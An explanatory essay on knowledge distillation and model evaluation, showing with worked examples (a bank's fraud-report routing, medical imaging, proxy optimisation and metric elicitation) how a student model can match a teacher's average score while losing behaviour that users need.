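# Distilled models and average scores: specifying, keeping and testing the behaviour that users need

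## What distillation copies and what an average score reports

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning technique in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and accurate, while the student is small and takes little compute to run. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that a single small model could learn to imitate a large ensemble, which averages the predictions of many models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique and introduced the training loss from which most later work starts.

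People distil mainly to save money, time and memory. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) puts the cost of a large teacher at roughly 1.90 to 7.70 dollars per thousand decisions, against 0.19 to 0.38 dollars for a tuned model of 8 billion parameters on one fully used GPU. Small models also fit on hardware too weak for the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (2026) reports a student for controlling energy use in buildings with 78% fewer parameters, 64% less memory use and 38% less delay. Consumer products use distillation too. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple's vice president of AI described the company's 2026 models as "distillation-based", with Google's Gemini as the source.

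Anyone who replaces a teacher model with its student needs to know whether the student can do the teacher's job. The usual test compares the two models on a single average score, and how much we can learn from it depends on what the training copies.

### Soft targets and the distillation loss

An ordinary classifier learns from hard labels, which mark one answer as right and all the others as equally wrong. A trained teacher gives more information because it puts a probability on every answer, and some wrong answers are more probable than others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher shown a photograph of a BMW may put only a tiny probability on "garbage truck", but that is still many times the probability it puts on "carrot". These full sets of probabilities are called soft targets, and they carry information about how the teacher generalises.

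A confident teacher pushes most of them so close to zero that they barely affect training. The remedy is a temperature $T$ in the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores $z_i$ (its logits) into probabilities:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Three answers with logits 5, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 95%, 5% and under 1% at $T=1$, and about 57%, 27% and 16% at $T=4$. The order stays the same, but at $T=4$ the lower-ranked answers have enough probability for the student to learn from them. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during training, and the student returns to $T=1$ afterwards.

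The loss itself is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest:

$$L = -\alpha \sum_i y_i \ln q_i^{(1)} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \ln q_i^{(T)}$$

The first term rewards the right answer and the second rewards agreement with the teacher. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the first term. The gradients from the soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the terms. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at $T=20$, it made 74 errors.

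The second term has a simple reading in terms of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a bank customer writes about a payment that looks unfamiliar, and a model must classify the message as "card query", "fraud report" or "complaint". The teacher gives these labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The terms of the sum are $0.6\ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.173$, $0.3\ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.330$ and $0.1\ln(0.1/0.1) = 0$, so the divergence is 0.157. Both models choose "card query", so counting first choices would show no difference between them. But a bank that forwards every message with at least a 20% chance of fraud would forward this one if it used the teacher's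 probabilities and not if it used the student's.

Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the cross-entropy with soft targets equals the teacher's own entropy plus this divergence. The teacher does not change during training, so lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the divergence. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the example gives the "reverse" KL, which is 0.120. Forward KL penalises a student for giving too little probability to answers that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for giving too much to answers that are unlikely under the teacher. Song and Zheng illustrate the difference with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Training with forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and the gap between them, whereas reverse KL fits it to one peak and leaves out the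 other.

### Teacher text and on-policy distillation

A language model makes a long chain of such predictions, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each depends on all the text before it. The simplest way to distil one is to have the teacher write answers and train the student to reproduce them. This works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. However, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, whereas in use it must continue from its own, and an early error can lead it into text its training never covered. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning showing that if the student errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, its extra loss over $T$ steps (here a length, not a temperature) can grow as $\epsilon T^2$ in the worst case, so doubling the length can quadruple that loss.

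On-policy distillation has the student write the text instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, gives the procedure in a form that is close to code:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer in a single pass and returns, for each token, the log-probability it would have assigned there.
3. The training program subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. The difference is an estimate of the reverse KL at that token.
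4. An update makes tokens with a positive difference less likely and tokens with a negative difference more likely.

The post compares on-policy distillation to a chess coach grading each of a novice's own moves, and training on teacher text to watching a grandmaster play from positions the novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. The post reproduces figures from Alibaba's Qwen team in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only whole answers raised a student model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 55.0% to 67.6%, using 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800 GPU hours.

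Each of the student's tokens is scored on its agreement with the teacher. In one example from the post, a small student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from what the student had already written. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. The usefulness of that guarantee depends on the quality of the teacher, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

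A good student also doesn't have to be a close copy of its teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the method, students of the same size and design as their teacher outscored it on school mathematics problems, so their answers must have differed from the teacher's. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes generalisation, which is how often a model gives the right answers on new cases, from fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, right or wrong.

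### What the average leaves out

An aggregate metric is one number that averages performance over many cases, and accuracy is the most familiar. A well-known example comes from *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019), which reports that a student with 40% fewer parameters than Google's language model BERT kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. The 97% is a ratio of two averages over nine tasks, 77.0 for the student and 79.5 for BERT. On one of these tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the student scored 59.9 and BERT scored 69.3. Guessing gets about 50 on that task, so the student lost roughly half of BERT's margin over chance. The paper includes the full table of scores, but the 97% is the figure people quote.

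Hinton and colleagues deliberately produced a starker case by removing every 3 from the images used to train a student on handwritten digits. The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, which is still 97.9% accuracy, but 133 of those errors fell on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors on threes occurred because the bias that the student adds to its score for "3" was far too low. With that bias corrected, the student made 109 errors, 14 of them on threes. Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, while the error rate on threes dropped from 13% to 1.4%. The student had clearly learned a good deal about a digit that was absent from its training images.

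The threes are a slice, a subset of cases that share a feature. A model's score on a slice can change a lot without changing its average score. In an invented example, a bank tests an assistant on 1,000 customer messages, of which 950 are routine and 50 are fraud reports that the assistant must pass to a human.

| Invented example | Routine messages right (of 950) | Fraud reports passed on (of 50) | Total right (of 1,000) | Accuracy | Share of fraud reports passed on |
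|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 893 | 47 | 940 | 94.0% | 94% |
| Student | 905 | 35 | 940 | 94.0% | 70% |

Fraud reports make up 5% of the test, so a fall of 24 percentage points in the student's accuracy on them lowers its overall accuracy by only 1.2 points, which twelve more correct routine answers offset exactly. A student that got 940 routine messages right and missed every fraud report would also score 94.0%.

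### The retention assumption

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, gives a name to the inference that goes wrong here. Let $m$ be the main metric, $T$ the teacher and $S$ the student. Let $c_i$ stand for some other capability that matters in use, such as calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right). The retention assumption is that

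$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\Longrightarrow\; c_i(S) \approx c_i(T).$$

The right side needs separate evidence because it is a claim about everything else the buyer of the student model cares about, while the left side is a fact about one number.

Wang explains the gap by treating distillation as a projection. Let $\Phi(M,x)$ be the list of everything one could observe about a model $M$ on an input $x$, including its answer, its probabilities, the sources it cites and whether it declines to answer. Training and evaluation use only some of these entries, and the projection $P_A$ keeps those and discards the rest. For a student $S$ and teacher $T$, distillation aims at $P_A\Phi(S,x) \approx P_A\Phi(T,x)$ on the inputs in its training set. This does not imply $\Phi(S,x) \approx \Phi(T,x)$, just as the points (3, 1) and (3, 9) share a first coordinate but are far apart. *A Statistical Perspective on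 Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a compatible point about accuracy. Accuracy depends mainly on which answer the model ranks first, so a student can score well with probabilities quite unlike the teacher's.

There are really two ways to lose something in this picture. An entry may be missing from the comparison, or the entry may be there while the inputs that matter are rare. The bank's trouble is the second kind. Its test does check whether each fraud report reached a human, and then averages the result away. Wang's definition of an off-metric loss, a teacher–student difference that the headline score does not measure, allows for both:

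$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_c}\big[\,d_c(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x))\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a stress distribution, a set of cases chosen because capability $c$ matters in them; $\phi_c$ is an observable proxy for the capability; and $d_c$ measures the difference between the two models. For the bank, $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the 50 fraud reports, $\phi_c$ is whether the model passed the message on, and $d_c$ is 1 when teacher and student differ and 0 when they agree. Even the table does not determine the loss exactly. If the student missed the same three reports as the teacher and twelve others, the loss is 12/50, or 0.24. If it caught those three and missed fifteen that the teacher had passed on, the loss is 18/50, or 0.36.

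This argument about validity establishes that a student can match the score and lose the capability. It does not establish how often that happens or how often researchers rely on the assumption, and the student that had never seen a 3 shows that a good deal can carry over without being deliberately taught. Wang writes that most distillation research does not state what the student loses beyond the main metric, and supports the discussion with a checklist of 50 works. The checklist sorts them by the kind of evidence they supply, broadly "retention evidence" (task scores, compression, speed) or "loss evidence" (a difference between teacher and student outside the main metric). It gives no totals, and Wang says it is not a systematic meta-analysis. Only two of its rows, for Hinton and colleagues and for DistilBERT, have a label that mentions retention. Many of the others are studies of one particular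 loss, and a few, such as the proposals for model cards and datasheets, involve no student.

The checklist therefore cannot show what share of distillation papers omit their losses. It shows only that researchers can already measure losses in robustness, calibration, privacy and refusal behaviour one at a time, but that no general norm requires the maker of a student model to state which of these matter for its intended use. Wang proposes a short reporting template to fill this gap.

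## Check whether the headline score fits the decision

Wang's template describes losses after a student model has been trained. The bank could have found many of its problems before training, because it already knew how many fraud reports its test contained, what a missed report costs and how a miss affects the accuracy score.

### A metric audit

An audit of this kind starts from the decision and reaches the metric last:

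1. Name the decision that the model's output will inform, the outcome it should improve, and how people make the decision now.
2. Name the person who acts on the output, and note what reaches them: a label, a probability or a ranked list.
3. List the ways the output can be wrong and put a rough price on each, in a common unit.
4. Count the cases that this person can act on in a day or a week.
5. Go through the metric's formula and work out what it does with each of these answers.

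The bank has to decide whether to send each customer's message to the fraud team. If it misses a fraud report, a thief could empty the customer's account, while a needless referral wastes a few minutes. The team can also read only a limited number of messages a day. Accuracy counts both errors equally and ignores that limit.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) covers much of the fifth step for yes-or-no decisions. It matches metrics to decisions according to whether staff decide each case separately or fill a fixed number of places, and whether they know the cut-off for action when they choose the model.

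| | Staff decide each case separately | Staff can act on only k cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off known | Net benefit; accuracy if all errors cost the same | Precision at k, recall at k |
| Cut-off uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC |

Net benefit counts the cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of catching a case. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and log loss is the cross-entropy between the two. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Precision at k is the share of the top k cases that are positive, and recall at k is the share of all positive cases that appear in the top k.

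Accuracy is only a special case in the table, but published papers often use it. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

### What each error costs

Suppose the bank assigns a cost of 100 to a missed fraud report and 1 to a routine error. In the earlier table, the teacher missed 3 fraud reports and made 57 routine errors, for a total cost of 3 × 100 + 57 = 357. The student missed 15 and made 45 routine errors, for a total cost of 15 × 100 + 45 = 1,545. Both models are 94.0% accurate, but the student's mistakes cost more than four times as much.

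Even if the bank doubts the figure of 100, the choice of model hardly depends on it here. If each missed report has weight $w$, the totals are $3w + 57$ for the teacher and $15w + 45$ for the other model. These are equal only at $w = 1$, and the teacher has the lower total at any higher weight. With other models, the totals might be equal at a weight of 30 or 300, and the bank would then need a better estimate from the people affected by the errors.

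Flores and colleagues give the general form. Let $\pi$ be the share of messages that report fraud, FPR the share of routine messages that the model wrongly passes on, and FNR the share of fraud reports that it misses. If a false alarm has weight $c$ and a miss has weight $1-c$, the expected cost is

$$R(c) = c\,(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + (1-c)\,\pi\,\mathrm{FNR}.$$

Accuracy equals $1 - 2R(\tfrac12)$, so a buyer who ranks models by accuracy has set $c$ to one half, knowingly or not. The weight $c$ also sets the cut-off. When a model's probabilities are well calibrated, acting whenever the probability is at least $c$ gives the lowest expected cost. If a missed report costs 100 times as much as a needless referral, $c$ is 1/101, and the bank should pass on any message with at least about a 1% chance of fraud. The 20% cut-off in the earlier example would suit a bank for which a miss costs only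 four times as much as a needless referral. At 100 times, the bank needs a student model whose probabilities are reliable near 1%, which accuracy does not measure.

### A limit on how many cases staff can handle

If the fraud team can't read every message above the cut-off, the decision depends on how many it can read as well as on prices. For example, two models might rank the same ten messages, three of which report fraud. Model A ranks the fraud reports 1st, 2nd and 10th, and model B ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 4th. B has the higher AUC, 0.86 against 0.67, because it puts a fraud report above a routine message in 18 of the 21 possible pairs and A does so in only 14. But if the team has time to read only two messages, A gives it two fraud reports and B gives it one. If it has time for four, A still gives it two and B gives it all three.

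In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of applied work in government to argue that precision and recall at k are the metrics that matter, because resources for action are always finite. They call accuracy and AUC "noise" when the question is how well the model does on the cases staff can reach. Flores and colleagues still see a role for AUC when nobody yet knows k, and the ten messages illustrate why, because the better model changes between k = 2 and k = 4. De Unánue and Sobrino add that k is an institutional choice about how much to spend on which problem, so the engineer who trains the model shouldn't set it alone.

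### Slices that nobody labelled

The bank could at least count its fraud reports separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes subgroups that the test data did not label. One model in the study looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and had an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. Because 80% of the positive test cases had drains, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on the untreated patients whose lives were at risk.

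The radiologist's method of reading through errors works only if somebody notices a pattern. Experts can also list the subclasses in advance and label the test set with them. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures, a model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall caught 90.0% of the subtle ones. A third method groups the test images automatically and looks for groups with high error rates. It worked on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. It failed on a set of limb X-rays, where the groups barely differed in the features that mattered. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares the automatic approach with the usual practice of splitting patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex.

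Rare cases can also count for too much in an average score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI agents try to speed up software. The benchmark averages the results with a harmonic mean, which gives a task more weight the worse its result is. The ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight, depending on the agent, and in one case a single task carried a third. When a buyer compares two such scores, the gap between them can therefore come from a handful of tasks, although penalising severe failures may be sensible.

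### The wrong target

Every calculation so far has assumed that the test's right answers record the outcome people want, but sometimes they record something else. The best-known case is a commercial tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains the flaw. White patients had better access to care and so had higher costs than equally sick Black patients, who were therefore less likely to be chosen. A study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that fixing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, as cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. In a later analysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a measured difference between Black and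 white high-risk patients disappeared when the number of active chronic conditions replaced cost as the target.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts a similar case. Researchers looking for signs of a coming stroke found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. Their data recorded stroke diagnoses, so the model had largely learned to predict who goes to the doctor.

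Past decisions can distort the target too. Suppose a bank receives 100 fraud reports of one type. Its team acts on 90 and prevents every loss, and the other 10 customers lose money. The records show a loss rate of 10%, so a model trained on them ranks this type of report as fairly safe, although nearly all of these customers might have lost money without the team. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. If $X$ is what is known about a case, $Y$ is the recorded outcome and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without intervention, the bank wants $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X]$ but the records give $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$. Training only on cases where nobody intervened can fix this if, among cases that look alike in the data, the choice to intervene was unrelated to how they would have turned out without intervention.

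Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code for such predictors. Without guidance, the five newest models addressed the problem in 23% of their answers on child welfare, 2% on healthcare and 78% on employment. When the prompt described in plain words how interventions affect outcomes and what the predictions were for, the same models addressed it in 448 of 450 answers. The first step of the audit produces this description, so anyone who delegates the modelling to an AI system has good reason to write it down.

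### Equal scores under changed conditions

Even when the target is right and the slices are known, two models with the same score can behave differently once conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning test cases from the same source as the training data. They trained sets of models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out scores were similar across runs, but results varied on stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to probe a specific behaviour. If misleading training data were the only cause, all the runs would have failed in the same way.

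The bank could run into this problem if it distilled the same teacher twice. If nearly every fraud report in its data contains the word "fraud", one student may learn to detect that word and the other may learn to detect the description of a payment the customer never made. Both get the same score, but the first will miss a report that says "I never bought this".

Averaging can also hide changes within a single model. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses a dataset in which researchers compared benchmark scores before and after adding irrelevant text to the questions. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the median change was 0.7 percentage points in the mean score but 6.8 points on individual questions, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Similar scores can also hide differences between AI agents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a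 position paper that collects other groups' results, cites agent configurations with similar overall scores that differed by 31 percentage points on clarity. It also cites two designs with similar scores on single requests whose response times differed 4.2-fold in longer conversations.

### Goodhart's law

These gaps tend to widen when someone optimises the metric. In the 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had tracked it closely, and in most cases the relationship broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in 1975, and its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a neural network means making a measure the target. Their examples include English hospitals, which responded to targets for emergency waiting times by cancelling operations and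 keeping patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose a proxy score $M$ is the true goal $G$ plus an independent error $\xi$. Training many students and keeping the one with the highest $M$ selects for both a high $G$ and a high $\xi$. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, a student four points above average on the proxy is, on average, only two points above average on the goal. More selection still helps in this case. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when extreme errors are more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then, if the tails are heavy enough, lowers the expected value of the goal.

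Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* asks when maximising a proxy does harm, using a model from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all of them, the proxy depends on only some, and limited resources force trade-offs. Once the proxy is fully maximised, every feature it omits is at its minimum. This is because if an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for a feature that the proxy counts, so the proxy could still rise.

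Whether this does harm depends on how much the omitted features matter, and Neth states two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state that puts this feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

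Neth's example has two features, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below zero. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy counts only $x$, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a gain for someone who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first, so a proxy does most harm where things were already going fairly well.

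Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a different condition, called Compactness. Neth objects that Compactness yields harm only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and that it excludes every case where things can get only so bad.

This model fits a small student to the extent that capacity used for the benchmark is unavailable for anything else. The fit is loose because Neth's results concern the long run, whereas training stops after a set number of steps, and because some abilities improve together, as they did for the student that recognised threes without having seen one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a compatible result called Goldilocks' Law. Under its assumptions, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the status quo by pursuing a proxy, but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same proxy would cause a catastrophe.

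The natural remedy is to stop optimising when real performance starts to fall, but this requires a way to detect the fall. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics together, collecting qualitative accounts and involving the people affected. Neth agrees that a set of proxies can help but notes that it may still omit whatever nobody can measure. The bank could sensibly keep the fraud-report results out of both training and model selection, so that they remain an independent check. Distillation also adds another proxy, because the student's training rewards agreement with the teacher.

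### From the model to the deployed system

A model's good benchmark result doesn't show how well the finished product serves its users. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model, $S$ is what surrounds it (prompt, memory, search, tools, interface) and $C$ is the setting, including the users and whoever oversees the system. They describe two hypothetical medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other must first ask about allergies and current medication. Because both use the same model, testing $M$ alone cannot reveal this difference.

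Two studies support the argument. In the first, trained coders examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it. In the second, Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 conversations from three models under four kinds of prompt. A prompt that asked for support with checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 on a two-point scale but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. With about 15 conversations for each pairing of model and prompt, the study could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but the difference between the two models is large. A prompt that the bank tuned on the teacher may therefore do little for the student.

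One objection is that firms don't need benchmarks for this because they already measure use directly, through usage data and live experiments. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that firms do this, but reply that clicks, response times and completed tasks show whether a system meets the firm's goals, not whether users can check what the system tells them. This reply works against usage data of that kind, but is weaker against a firm that studies its own cases carefully. In an example Reynolds constructs, a law firm scores an assistant's memos on its own past requests, before and after a lawyer reviews them. The firm can base its decision on that study and doesn't need to infer anything from a benchmark. The objection therefore holds for firms that measure the behaviour they need, and Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves say that the stronger answer to their argument would be to standardise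 what practitioners already do.

### The case for averages

Average scores are still useful despite these criticisms, most obviously because they let people compare models. A bank choosing among twenty possible student models can't run a full study of each, but it can use a shared benchmark to make a shortlist. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) cites several studies in which tables of models' scores on many benchmarks were "low-rank", meaning that a few underlying numbers reproduce most of the table. In such cases, a summary score loses less information than the variety of benchmarks suggests. But this finding doesn't extend to a slice that none of the benchmarks contains.

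Small differences between averages deserve less trust. In *Position*, Oh (2026) compared leading models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better mean had a lead that was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would keep its lead with up to a fifth of the tasks removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. It is easy to fail one of three checks, but a buyer can run them without new experiments on any teacher and student with published results for each task.

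The other strong argument for pooling is statistical power. On the bank's 1,000 messages, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. The same rate on 50 fraud reports has a standard error of 3.4 points. Even a student that missed none of the 50 could, at 95% confidence, have a true miss rate of up to 5.8%. Reynolds's law firm also has to work with less precise results because it tests request types separately. It tests 200 requests of each type and tolerates defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. Requests about termination clauses pass with one defect in 200, because the upper confidence bound is 2.35%. When the test adds irrelevant cases to the search results, there are two defects and the bound rises to 3.11%, so the result is inconclusive. Requests about notice periods clearly fail, with 18 defects. Pooling the two types under ordinary conditions would give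 a more precise defect rate of 4.75%, but that figure describes neither type and would lead the firm to reject a use that its evidence supports. The need for power is a reason to collect more cases from the slices that matter, and pooling makes sense only where the slices lead to the same decision.

A headline score sometimes fits the decision. Flores and colleagues consider accuracy meaningful when all errors are about equally serious, the mix of cases is stable and the people concerned agree on the trade-offs. De Unánue and Sobrino accept a single objective when resources impose no limit and all users want the same thing, though they find this rare outside academic competitions. A student model that sorts a clerk's incoming mail into folders may come close to meeting these conditions if every misfiled message takes one click to move. The more accurate student is then better for the job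 because it leaves the clerk fewer messages to move.

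## Find out which errors stakeholders mind most

The bank has a harder problem than the clerk, because its errors differ in seriousness and its figure of 100 for a missed fraud report was only an assumption. The customers and the fraud team, whom the errors affect, might put it higher or lower. Asking them for a number is unlikely to settle it. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people about errors in cancer diagnosis. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

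Metric elicitation infers how much a person minds each kind of error from their answers to easier questions. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) proposed asking a person to choose repeatedly between two classifiers, and gave an algorithm that uses those choices to find the metric that reflects the person's preferences.

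### How the search works

A confusion matrix sorts a classifier's answers into four groups. For the bank, these are fraud reports passed on (true positives), fraud reports missed (false negatives), routine messages passed on (false positives) and routine messages left alone (true negatives). Let TP, FN, FP and TN be their shares of all messages. If a share $\pi$ of the messages report fraud, then FN is $\pi - \mathrm{TP}$ and FP is $1-\pi-\mathrm{TN}$, so TP and TN determine the whole matrix.

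Only some pairs (TP, TN) are achievable. A classifier that passes on everything is at $(\pi, 0)$ and one that passes on nothing is at $(0, 1-\pi)$. The better the data separate fraud reports from routine messages, the further other classifiers can get beyond the straight line between these two points. The achievable set is convex, because the bank could reach any point between two classifiers by tossing a weighted coin to choose which one handles each message. Its upper boundary consists of the classifiers that pass on a message whenever its true probability of fraud is above some cut-off.

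The metric to be found is linear:

$$\phi = m_{11}\,\mathrm{TP} + m_{00}\,\mathrm{TN}$$

The ratio $m_{11}/m_{00}$ is the number of false alarms that the person would accept to catch one more fraud report. Only the ratio matters, so Hiranandani and colleagues write the weights as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $\theta$ between 0° and 90° for anyone who values both kinds of right answer. If the probabilities vary smoothly, each angle has exactly one best point on the boundary, where the cut-off is $m_{00}/(m_{11}+m_{00})$. Finding the point the person prefers therefore reveals the weights. Along the boundary, $\phi$ rises to a single peak and then falls, so a binary search can find that point.

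Suppose a fraud-team manager would accept four false alarms for each extra report caught, but couldn't have named that figure. Hiranandani and colleagues test their method on a synthetic population in which half the cases are positive. Scaled to 1,000 messages, it gives these five classifiers for the first round:

| Classifier | Angle | Fraud reports passed on (of 500) | Routine messages left alone (of 500) | Value to the manager |
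|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 22.5° | 466 | 378 | 2,242 |
| 3 | 45° | 431 | 431 | 2,155 |
| 4 | 67.5° | 378 | 466 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 90° | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The manager sees the counts but not the last column, which is four times the reports plus the routine messages, and makes four choices:

1. Between 1 and 2, the manager takes 2. It misses 34 more reports, worth 136 false alarms, but avoids 378.
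2. Between 2 and 3, the manager takes 2 again, since 3 misses 35 more reports and avoids only 53 false alarms.
3. Between 3 and 4, the manager takes 3.
4. Between 4 and 5, the manager takes 4.

The peak is at or near classifier 2, so the search drops all angles above 45°. If the manager is consistent, the last two answers follow from the second and serve only as a check. The next round divides the remaining range in the same way and narrows it to between 0° and 22.5°. The third round includes a close choice between a classifier that catches 483 reports and leaves 321 routine messages alone and one that catches 474 reports and leaves 355 routine messages alone. The first catches nine more reports but raises 34 more false alarms, just within the manager's limit of 36. The range is then 5.6° to 16.9°, or between 3.3 and 10.2 false alarms per report.

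Each round takes four comparisons and halves the range, so the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Twenty comparisons are enough to reach 0.05 radians, about 3°, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. But 3° is coarse for a bank, because a range that wide can contain both a ratio of 20 to 1 (2.9°) and a ratio of 100 to 1 (0.6°). A bank that expects high ratios would do better to space its classifiers by ratio than by angle.

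### Wrong answers and small test sets

People also make mistakes. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a person may answer wrongly when two classifiers differ in value by less than $\epsilon_\Omega$, and otherwise answers correctly. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$ for the search, the error in either weight is then at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon + \frac{2}{k_0}\sqrt{2k_1\epsilon_\Omega},$$

where $k_0$ and $k_1$ are lower and upper limits on how densely the cases' probabilities lie near the best cut-off. Because of the square root, cutting the noise to a quarter only halves its contribution. The reason is visible in the manager's third round, where two rather different classifiers had almost the same value.

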